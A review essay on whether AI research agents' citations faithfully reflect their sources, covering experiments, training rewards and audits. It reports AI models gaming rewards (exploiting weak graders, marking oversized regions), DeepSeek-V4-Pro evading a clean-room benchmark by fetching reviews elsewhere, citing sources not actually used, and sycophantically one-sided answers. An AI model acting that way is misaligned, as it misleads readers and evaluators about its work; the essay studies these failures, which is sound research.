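Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate post-rationalised citation with the capital of Germany. A model that already associates Germany with Berlin may answer "Berlin" and cite a document that says so. The citation is correct because the document supports the claim, but the claim did not come from the document. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and causally influenced it.

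This requirement is stricter than fidelity, and a reader who compares the claim with the page will find nothing wrong. The same habit is dangerous because it can lead the model to cite a page that only mentions the right word. In the Berlin example, the model might cite a document about the city's nightlife.

Their experiment, now two years old, used Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents with citations:

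1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

A model that cites a bare phrase at the end of an unrelated text is probably matching words, since such a phrase is not evidence for anything. Among the 63 to 70% of answers that repeated the original phrase, Command R+ cited the passage containing the added phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

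Later work confirms the behaviour but finds it less often. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They also checked how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words, which the original study did not. For relevant but uncited passages, the added words accounted for citations in 9.1 to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words of the model's answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, it cited the plot summary instead. The model, the choice of phrase and the scoring all differed from the 2024 study, so the lower figures don't show that models have improved.

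Khan and Bhuyan concede that their result can be read another way. A model told to answer from the passages is arguably following instructions when it cites the one where the words "Heath Ledger plays the" were planted. I would go further and say that the planted phrase can't show that the answer came from the model's training, only that matching words make a model more likely to cite a passage.

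Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test that directly in *Cited but Unused*. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the date for the Seljuk Empire, but the model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. Six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters kept the original number in 1.2 to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of those answers included a citation, about the same share as among answers that followed the altered passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used the source.

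The rate depends on how far the researchers move the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore counts some cases where a model sensibly rejects an absurd date. An early version also left the original date in the passages' titles, and correcting this lowered the same model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. More fundamentally, the method works only when the page contradicts what the model learned in training, so it can't measure how often models write from training when the two agree, which is the usual case.

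Abbas and colleagues also conclude that checking whether a passage supports a claim cannot expose these citations, because the model picks a passage that agrees with its claim. That is true for unaltered pages. In their experiment, though, no passage contained the model's number, and the small checking models missed the contradiction. A person who opened the passage on the Seljuks would have seen the wrong date at once.

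Two remedies look unpromising so far. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, but even its most confident warnings were wrong more often than right. The second remedy is to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer a question, then replaced the document in the models' working memory before asking about the source. The models' account of their source never changed, although they could quote the new document. When the researchers instead copied in the internal state from another run, with the same question and answer but a different document, the account matched the other run every time. A model that reports using a source is therefore relying on a trace left while it answered, without rechecking the document. It is still unknown whether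 that trace is accurate.

### The amount and position of text

Showing a model too little of a source causes errors. Chaganti (*On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, 2026) had a model small enough for a laptop write cited briefs on 63 research questions, varying only how much of each source it saw. The cited source supported 45% of the cited claims when the model saw 400 characters per source, and 58% when it saw 1,500. When Chaganti supplied the most relevant papers instead of the ones a search had found, the same increase in text raised the share from 37% to 58%. Most of the improvement came between 400 and 800 characters.

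The whole velorane passage would fit into 400 characters, but the first 400 characters of a full paper would probably cover only the start of the abstract. The result is causal for this one model and gives some support to the worry about tools that cut pages short. Repairing the brief afterwards was a poor substitute, because removing or rewriting weak claims raised the share of claims with support but left the briefs citing fewer of the relevant papers.

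Even 1,500 characters is only about the length of an abstract, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent reads dozens of full pages. Chaganti cites a 2026 analysis by Xia in which several small models recovered the same evidence less well from a long input than from a compact one. This comes close to isolating the effect of length, because the evidence stayed the same while the surrounding text grew. But when Abbas and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one, three, five or ten passages, the share of answers drawn from training fell only from 9.1% with one to 7.7% with ten. Ten passages is still little reading for a research agent. Vectara's error rates rise with article length, but this is only a correlation, because long articles may also be more technical.

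There is less evidence about the effect of position. None of these experiments tests it properly, by putting the same passage at the beginning, middle and end of the same long input and counting the errors each time. Khan and Bhuyan always added their phrase at the end of a passage, and they acknowledge that its position may have contributed to the effect. On this evidence, the idea that models misreport a source because of its position in the input is a conjecture. Belem and colleagues observed that errors tend to occur towards the end of a summary, but this is a correlation and concerns position in the output.

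### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the grader never opens the cited pages, citing the wrong page doesn't lower the score, and adding a citation may even raise it. Training could then produce reports with many citations that don't support their claims well. The experiments establish only parts of this argument, though it is persuasive.

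Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied invented references rather than misreadings of real ones. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to models at several stages of training. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in models that had been through the later stages but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. He then built a simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations. It rated the later models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they cited more.

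The effect of the request is causal, since only the prompt changed. The reward explanation is a conjecture, and Naboulsi's own verdict on it is "possibly, but not proven". He never altered a reward, and a model that has learned to follow instructions will also produce more references when asked for them. He had also predicted that training would raise fabrication most where the pressure to fabricate was greatest, and it didn't.

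In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) varied the grader. They trained copies of one model to meet checklists for medical and scientific answers, some with a weak grader and some with a strong one. Three more capable models then reviewed the checklist items for which the trained model had newly gained credit. With the weak grader, all three reviewers rejected 39% of these items early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders most often erred by accepting answers that met only one of two requirements or were merely on the right topic.

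A grader that judged citations in the same way would accept a page that supports only half of the cited sentence, or one that only shares its subject. The strong grader's checklists mostly rewarded including things, and judges working without a checklist found that factual correctness had fallen. These results are causal evidence that a model trained with a weak grader learns to exploit the grader's errors. Applying them to citations is an inference, because none of the checklists tested citations.

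Rewarding agents only for correct answers doesn't seem to improve their citation. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planted-phrase test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards based mainly on the final answer. Two followed the planted phrase about as often as the original model. The third followed it slightly more often, with a clear difference on one of the four sets of questions. The agents had also been through other training, and the test gave them fixed passages instead of letting them search, so this evidence is correlational. The test could also have missed a change of less than about seven points.

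Published training methods vary in how closely the grader looks at sources. *O-Researcher* (2026) has a judge rate the report's quality. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a paper on agents that write and answer peer reviews, check the citations against a list. *DR Tulu* (2025) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) have a judge compare each claim with the cited text.

| Method | What the grader compares | A fault it could miss |
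|---|---|---|
| *O-Researcher* | The report with the question, for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and following instructions | Trial A cited for the falls in Trial B |
| *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* | Citations in the text with the reference list | The same, if the list includes Trial A |
| *AgentCPM-Report* | The works cited with a list of correct ones | A false statement about Trial A, if Trial A is on the list |
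| *DR Tulu*, *DEEPRUBRIC* | Each claim with the cited excerpt | A qualification that appears elsewhere in the source |

Even the last kind of reward depends on its wording. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* may call a statement "fully supported" when the excerpt supports most of the information in it. If a model cited Trial A for the statement "In 1,900 adults aged 40 to 65 with high blood pressure, velorane lowered systolic pressure by 6.1 mmHg more than placebo at 12 weeks", the judge could give it the top rating, because only the number of participants is wrong. Training on that score would do little to make the model remove conflations like this one.

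Rewards that check citations can still work. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about page images and mark the region that contains the evidence. Without the rewards for marking the right region, citation precision fell from 36.05% to 20.56% and answer accuracy from 60.00% to 54.20%. This is causal evidence, but it concerns places on a page rather than the meaning of sentences. Even with the rewards, nearly two-thirds of the citations were wrong. When the researchers kept the reward for covering the evidence during the search but dropped the one for the final citation, the model gamed its reward by marking excessively large regions, and precision fell to 13.15%.

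For written reports, *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards an agent for identifying each intermediate fact, citing a source that supports it and connecting the facts to the answer. Agents trained this way beat agents trained only on final answers across several search benchmarks and took fewer shortcuts. Zahraei and colleagues' experiment, in which rebuilt preference pairs halved the gap, is more direct evidence that training can make a model report its sources more faithfully, because search benchmarks don't measure fidelity directly.

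Gains from a new reward may also be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) used a smaller training budget to rerun a method that rewards true statements in long answers. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a second set of questions, about a tenth of the published improvement. The answers also became less detailed, so some of the gain may have come from saying less.

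## Audits of deep research reports

Auditors compare the claims in a finished report with the pages it cites. The errors they find can come from any stage of the work, including searching, note-taking and drafting. Audits are therefore the best evidence of how often cited pages fail to support a report's claims, but they rarely show where an error began, whereas experiments isolate a single cause.

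### Links that work, facts that are missing

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with inline citations. The models ran inside the researchers' own agent, not in the companies' research products. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench, which sets PhD-level research tasks, and BrowseComp, which asks short questions with hard-to-find answers. The paper reports 130 queries, but its success rates (the share of queries for which a model produced valid citations) include 83.3%, 93.3% and 16.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives those percentages, while 25, 28 and 5 out of 30 do, so each model may have answered only 30 queries.

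A program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, extracts the citations, so it finds the same ones every time and cannot make any up. It recognises numbered references, footnotes, inline links and bare addresses, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. The researchers then fetched each cited page and gave every pair a pass or fail for the link, the page's relevance and its factual support for the sentence. A language model judged the last two.

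| Model | Success (%) | Link works (%) | Page relevant (%) | Facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
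| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

The eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored above 94% for links and above 80% for relevance, but their fact scores ranged from 39 to 77%. One of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. A reader who clicked its citations would nearly always reach a page on the right subject, but more than half the time the page would not support the claim. Newer models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 23 points and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.4 by 11.

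Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more also get more wrong because they have to combine more passages. GPT-5 Mini, with 1,272 cited passages, had the lowest fact score of the eleven models. This is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways. A model can also score well by citing only its safest claims. Finding claims that should have had a citation requires measuring recall, which Hirsch and colleagues did for three open-source systems.

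### What counts as a failure

The fact judge passes a claim if the cited page supports it or is consistent with it. It fails a claim if the page contradicts it, if the facts are absent, or if the judge is uncertain. For example, if a report cites Trial A for Trial B's finding that more patients over 70 fell on velorane, the claim fails because the finding is absent from the cited page, though it is true of Trial B. The paper doesn't break the failures down, so a fact score of 48% doesn't show how many of the other 52% of claims were false or contradicted by the cited pages. Still, a reader can't verify a claim from a cited page that lacks the facts.

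The rule that applies a citation backwards to earlier uncited sentences can also lower the score. In this invented example, a report links to Trial A only at the end of a passage: "Velorane went on sale in 2019. It relaxes the blood vessels. At 12 weeks it lowered systolic pressure by 6.1 mmHg more than placebo." The writer may have meant the link to cover only the last sentence, which the trial report supports. The program pairs all three sentences with the link, and the first two fail because the trial report doesn't mention sales or how the drug works. The rule is fair to the many reports in which one link is meant to cover a whole paragraph, but it penalises a model that mixes background knowledge with cited findings.

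The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but did not report how often they agreed with it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that the earlier DeepResearch Bench evaluation also tested whether cited pages supported the claims, with accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The two audits share some questions but used different systems and judges, so neither range is a general error rate for research agents.

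### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also ran an experiment on search depth. They limited how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make, and tested seven limits from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
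| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

GPT-5.4's support score fell by 62 percentage points, or 79% of its starting value, and Claude's fell by 22 points, or 28%. The paper gives the average fall as "approximately 42%", but it is 42 percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so neither would have revealed the fall in support.

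The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on, and the number may be small. The smallest sample that gives 78.6% is 14 citations, of which 11 passed, and Claude's 80.0% could be four out of five. If the samples were about that small, chance could explain Claude's fall between the first row and the last, although a decline at almost every step makes that less likely. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but its final score of 16.7% at 150 tool calls is odd. It scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made 73 to 211 calls, and the two scores are hard to reconcile if those were calls per report. GPT-5.4's score still falls by 41 points if the comparison ends at 100 calls.

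The researchers blame information overload, meaning that a model with more sources to combine is more likely to mix them up. Raising the cap did lower the score, but the experiment doesn't establish that overload was the cause. An agent that has searched more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, and a sentence with four figures can be wrong in more places than a sentence with one.

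The judge could also have caused part of the fall. The paper states no limit on page length for the fact judge, but its pseudocode gives both judges the same page text, and the relevance judge received only 5,000 characters. If the fact judge's text was cut at the same point, any fact further down the page would have counted as absent.

A fixed cut-off could make scores decline with search depth if deeper searching leads agents to facts that appear later in their sources, which is plausible. Otherwise, it would lower scores at every depth without producing a decline. An agent with two tool calls may write mostly from search snippets and abstracts, while one with 100 has time to open the full report of Trial A and find the one-year result on the ninth page, which a judge reading only the first 5,000 characters would not see. Scoring the same citations again with the complete sources would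 show whether the cut-off explains the decline.

Even if the whole drop is real, it doesn't justify limiting agents to two tool calls, because the experiment didn't measure what the shorter searches missed. An agent that stopped after finding Trial A could cite it perfectly and never learn about the falls in Trial B.

### Statements, sources and one-sided answers

When a cited page doesn't support a claim, another page in the agent's source list may still support it. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates these claims from those that no listed source supports. It splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. One grid records which sources each statement cites. The other records which sources support each statement, cited or not, based on GPT-5's reading of every source.

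Here are both grids combined for an invented report. Its sources are Trial A, Trial B and a press release about Trial A's first 12 weeks.

| Statement | Trial A | Press release | Trial B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velorane beat placebo by 6.1 mmHg at 12 weeks. | supports | cited, supports | |
| The difference at one year was 0.8 mmHg. | supports | cited | |
| More adults over 70 fell on velorane. | | | cited, supports |
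| Velorane is safe for most older people. | | cited | cited |

Two of the five citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 40%. The grid has four supporting pairs and the report cites two of them, so citation thoroughness is 50%. Only the last of the four statements is unsupported, because Trial A supports the second even though the report cites the wrong page for it. Trials A and B together support every statement that has any support, so two of the three sources are necessary, but the report never cites Trial A.

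The researchers derived their eight measures from complaints users made in an earlier study. They put 303 questions to nine public systems, including five deep research agents, and collected the answers with browser scripts. The judge made about 80,000 decisions about support. The results date from August 2025, and the figures below are percentages.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
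|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debate questions without statements on both sides | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers with the top confidence rating | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 87.5 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 14.5 |
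| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 53.6 |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support what has support | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 50.3 |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting pairs that the text cites | 87.5 | 83.5 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 27.1 |

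GPT-5's agent did clearly better than the others on most measures. Listing many sources did not guarantee quality. YouChat listed 57 sources per answer, three times as many as GPT-5, but cited only a third of them, and three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed.

Some of the more extreme figures are inconsistent. Perplexity's reports averaged 30 statements and about six citations, three or four of which (58%) were accurate. But only about seven statements per report were relevant, and just 2.5% of those had any support, or fewer than one supported statement in every five reports. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant, such as introductions. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table and 40.3% in its text. The support judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human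 labels on 100 test cases. The researchers also excluded the roughly 15% of sources their software couldn't read, so a statement backed only by a paywalled article would count as unsupported. The gap between GPT-5 and the rest is probably too wide for these problems to explain, but small differences between the others mean little.

One-sidedness is the measure closest to selective quotation. The 168 debate questions come from ProCon, a nonpartisan website about contested issues, and each leans one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer avoids the label if it contains at least one statement on each side, so nineteen arguments against alternative energy and one in favour would be enough. Even so, every agent gave one-sided answers to more than half the questions. When Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's agent about the same debate in two questions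 that leaned opposite ways, it gave a one-sided answer each time, agreeing with the side the question favoured.

Whether a one-sided report is unfaithful depends on what the agent read. Somebody who asks why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels has asked for one side. If every page the agent found took that side, a one-sided report would be faithful and the fault would lie in the search, but if half the pages disagreed and the report left them out, it would be selective. The audit labels the statements in the answer as for or against but doesn't label the sources, so it can't distinguish these cases. Labeling the sources too would be fairly simple, since the judge already reads all of them.

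How confident an answer sounds is a poor guide to how balanced it is. In its ordinary search mode, Perplexity was one-sided on over 83% of debate questions and sounded very confident in more than 90% of its answers. The research agents hedged much more, and fewer than 20% of their answers counted as overconfident. Copilot's agent gave no overconfident answers but was the most one-sided of the five.

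### Real papers that don't support the claim

Biomedical papers have permanent identifiers, which makes it easier to check whether a cited paper exists. In one answer collected in *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a model reported that a covid vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave was for an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

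Jeong built a set of 12,553 biomedical questions. Because they are unsolved, a model can't score well by repeating a known answer with its usual reference. Three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, could use ten tools to search sources such as PubMed and trial registries. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, only 0.7% had identifiers that didn't exist. The first count was more than ten times too high because the software recorded papers as missing when a database temporarily refused a request.

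For each citation that resolved, GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract of the cited record and decided whether it supported the claim, partly supported it or did not support it. "Wrong paper" means the record did not support the claim, which was the verdict for 15.9% of 4,649 citations. The name is slightly misleading because it covers not only the eye study, where the identifier pointed to a different work from the one the model had named, but also correctly identified papers that don't contain the claim.

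Abstracts can leave out details that a claim rests on. When Jeong had 149 citations judged again with the full text, the rate was 16.1%. Changing the judge affected the rate more, as Claude Opus 4.7 put it at 10.6%. A person without medical expertise then reviewed 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had rejected or disagreed about. The person rejected 6, compared with 18 for GLM-5.1 and 11 for Claude. The models may be too strict, or the person may have accepted papers just for being on the right topic. Settling this would require a review by experts, which has not yet been done.

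Jeong's headline failure rate of 15.9% is smaller than the share of citations that only partly supported their claims. GLM-5.1 classed 46.7% of the citations as partial support and only 37.4% as full support. Claude classed 28.1% as partial, which leaves about 61% with full support. Onweller and colleagues make no allowance for partial support, which explains much of the gap between their failure rates of 23 to 61% and Jeong's 15.9%.

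The rate also varied between models when each judged its own work, from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though the GLM-5.1 figure is based on only 97 citations. When Claude judged GLM-5.1's work, the rate was higher, at 64.9%.

An overall grade would not have exposed the wrong citations, because answers that cited a wrong paper were about as likely as others to meet the requirement to cite real evidence for their main claims. In 73% of the answers that met this requirement despite a wrong citation, another citation did support its claim, so a reader who checked only that one would have missed the error.

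Jeong also had a language model write reference answers, which many benchmarks use for grading. Nearly all the paper identifiers in these answers were real, but about 74% led to papers that didn't support the claim they were cited for. Grading agents by how well their citations match such answers would reward misattribution.

### Comparing agents with systematic reviews

An agent can cite every page accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion if it reads the wrong pages or weighs them badly. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a joint conclusion. Its benchmark, SciConBench, turns each review's objective into a question and uses the experts' conclusion as the answer. It had 9,214 questions by October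 2026.

The scoring splits the agent's and the experts' conclusions into atomic claims. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share it contradicts. Recall is the share of the experts' claims that the agent's conclusion covers. If an agent makes 20 claims, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers 3 of the experts' 6 claims, its recall is 0.5. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.47 in this example.

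Because the reviews are online, an agent could look up the answer. The researchers also ran a "clean-room" version in which software removes Cochrane pages, pages that match the review's title, and search results published after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around an early version by recalling a review's identifier and fetching the text from another database. On 268 reviews published after the first set of models had finished training, the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 with open access and 0.337 in the clean room. The experts' own conclusions for 100 of the reviews scored 0.95, so the scoring method accounts for little of the agents' lost score.

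Depending on the system, 45 to 84% of the conclusions contained at least one claim that the review contradicted. Longer conclusions are more likely to fail this test because a single error is enough. GPT-5.1 with search tools had the highest rate, but it made 54 claims per conclusion, and the review contradicted only 4.3% of them.

An agent can contradict a review without misreporting the sources it read. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, about surgery to remove blood clots after a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain, the agent wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery, and named two of the trials. The Cochrane review, drawing on the wider evidence, concluded that surgery may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The agent's sentence could describe the two trials fairly and still answer the question poorly. It is harder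 to excuse Gemini 3 Pro for writing that "high-quality evidence" supported a diet for preventing heart disease, when the review of that diet rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty.

The agents' logs provide the clearest evidence about fidelity. In 18 of 20 randomly chosen runs, Jung and colleagues found failures in how the agent combined the evidence. Some agents claimed that a treatment works even after retrieving a review that called the evidence "very uncertain". Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. Only six runs had problems with finding or choosing sources. Twenty logs are too few for a reliable percentage, but they suggest that better search alone would not fix most of these conclusions.

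Three public services did not do much better, even though the researchers let them use the reviews. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, and Google's AI Mode scored 0.361. For each service, about half or more of the conclusions contradicted the review on at least one point.

SciConBench scores a report's conclusion without checking its citations. The other audits check citations, but not whether the cited sources are reliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

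### Newer models

Most of the audited models are no longer their companies' best. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra since the versions that Onweller and colleagues tested. Lee compares GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5.1, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The systems in the 2025 audit by Venkit and colleagues are older still. The open-weight models in Jeong's audit are more recent, but GLM-5.1 has also had successors. Jeong also ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions, but did not audit their citations.

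SciConBench is the exception, because its creators keep testing new models. These are clean-room results for an earlier and a later model from each company:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.264 | 0.481 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.194 |
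| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.372 | 0.299 |

The later models answered questions from a different set of 185 reviews, published between July 2025 and September 2026, so the comparison is rough. All three companies' models now cover more of what the experts concluded, but only OpenAI's also became much more precise. Of the seven models in the September 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best recall and the lowest precision, perhaps because it includes more material that the reviews don't discuss. The results give no sign that the problem has gone away with newer models, but they can't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol cites its pages more accurately than GPT-5.4 did.

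Epoch AI, a research group, has tested more recent models on its own staff's work. The 11 tasks range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, none of the six models in a follow-up test met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings.

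This was not a test of citations, and 11 tasks from one organisation are a narrow sample. But a model that can't pick out a source's key finding may leave it out of the report, and none of these citation checks would catch the omission.

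## Tracing errors through multi-agent systems

When a multi-agent system publishes an unsupported sentence, a developer needs to know which agent went wrong to fix the system. Language models often fail to identify that agent from the log. *AgentHallu*, a benchmark, tested 13 models on agent runs in which people had marked the step responsible for each hallucination. The best model found the right step only 41.1% of the time.

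Hirsch and colleagues check each agent's output against what that agent received, then trace errors in the finished report back to where they began. They used this method on AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026.

### Testing one agent against its inputs

The test assumes that everything an agent received was correct. The agent then has two duties, which are to write only what its inputs support and to carry over their citations. After discarding sentences that need no citation, a language model takes each remaining sentence through four steps:

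1. It copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the label is *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation of their own. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the label is *reliance on uncited input*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the label is *uncited output*.
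4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the label is *insufficient citations*.

Suppose an orchestrator receives three notes. The first reads "At 12 weeks, velorane lowered systolic pressure by 6.1 mmHg more than placebo" and cites Trial A. The second reads "More adults over 70 fell on velorane than on placebo" and cites Trial B. The third, "Patients take velorane once a day", has no citation.

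| Sentence in the report | Cites | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At one year, velorane lowered systolic pressure by 6.1 mmHg more than placebo. | A | Hallucination |
| Velorane is a once-daily drug. | A | Reliance on uncited input |
| At 12 weeks, velorane beat placebo by 6.1 mmHg. | none | Uncited output |
| Velorane lowered blood pressure at 12 weeks, but more adults over 70 fell on it than on placebo. | A | Insufficient citations |

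A sentence gets only the label for the first step it fails, so an invented claim without a link counts as a hallucination. The hallucination label also covers true statements that the agent added from its training. In one of the paper's examples, an orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food and added two points that its notes didn't support. The cited page discussed some of this material, so a reader who opened it might have found less wrong with the description than the label suggests.

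In other cases the test may be too lenient. Like the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC*, it can label a statement fully supported when the documents support only most of it. The automated label matched the human one on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

### Error rates by agent

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each question. In MS-Agent, a reporter writes the first draft and the orchestrator edits it. An excerpt counts as a mistake if cutting it out of the page removed context it needed.

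| System | Agent | Model | Mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9 |
| | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0 |
| | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8 |
| | Searcher, summary of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0 |
| | Searcher, excerpt from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8 |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8 |
| | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6 |
| | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6 |
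| | Searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9 |
| | Searcher, excerpt from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4 |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5 |
| | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 |
| | Searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9 |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, while AI-Q's searcher, which writes one summary from the top three search results, got 62.0% of its sentences wrong. That comparison mixes different models, but model strength can't explain a similar gap in MS-Agent, where the stronger model did worse. GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system, summarised single pages and made almost no mistakes. The researcher, which used the stronger GPT-5 mini, combined material from several pages and got nearly half its sentences wrong. A summary of one page has only one page to cite, but that can't explain the gap either, because 92%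 of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations rather than wrong citations.

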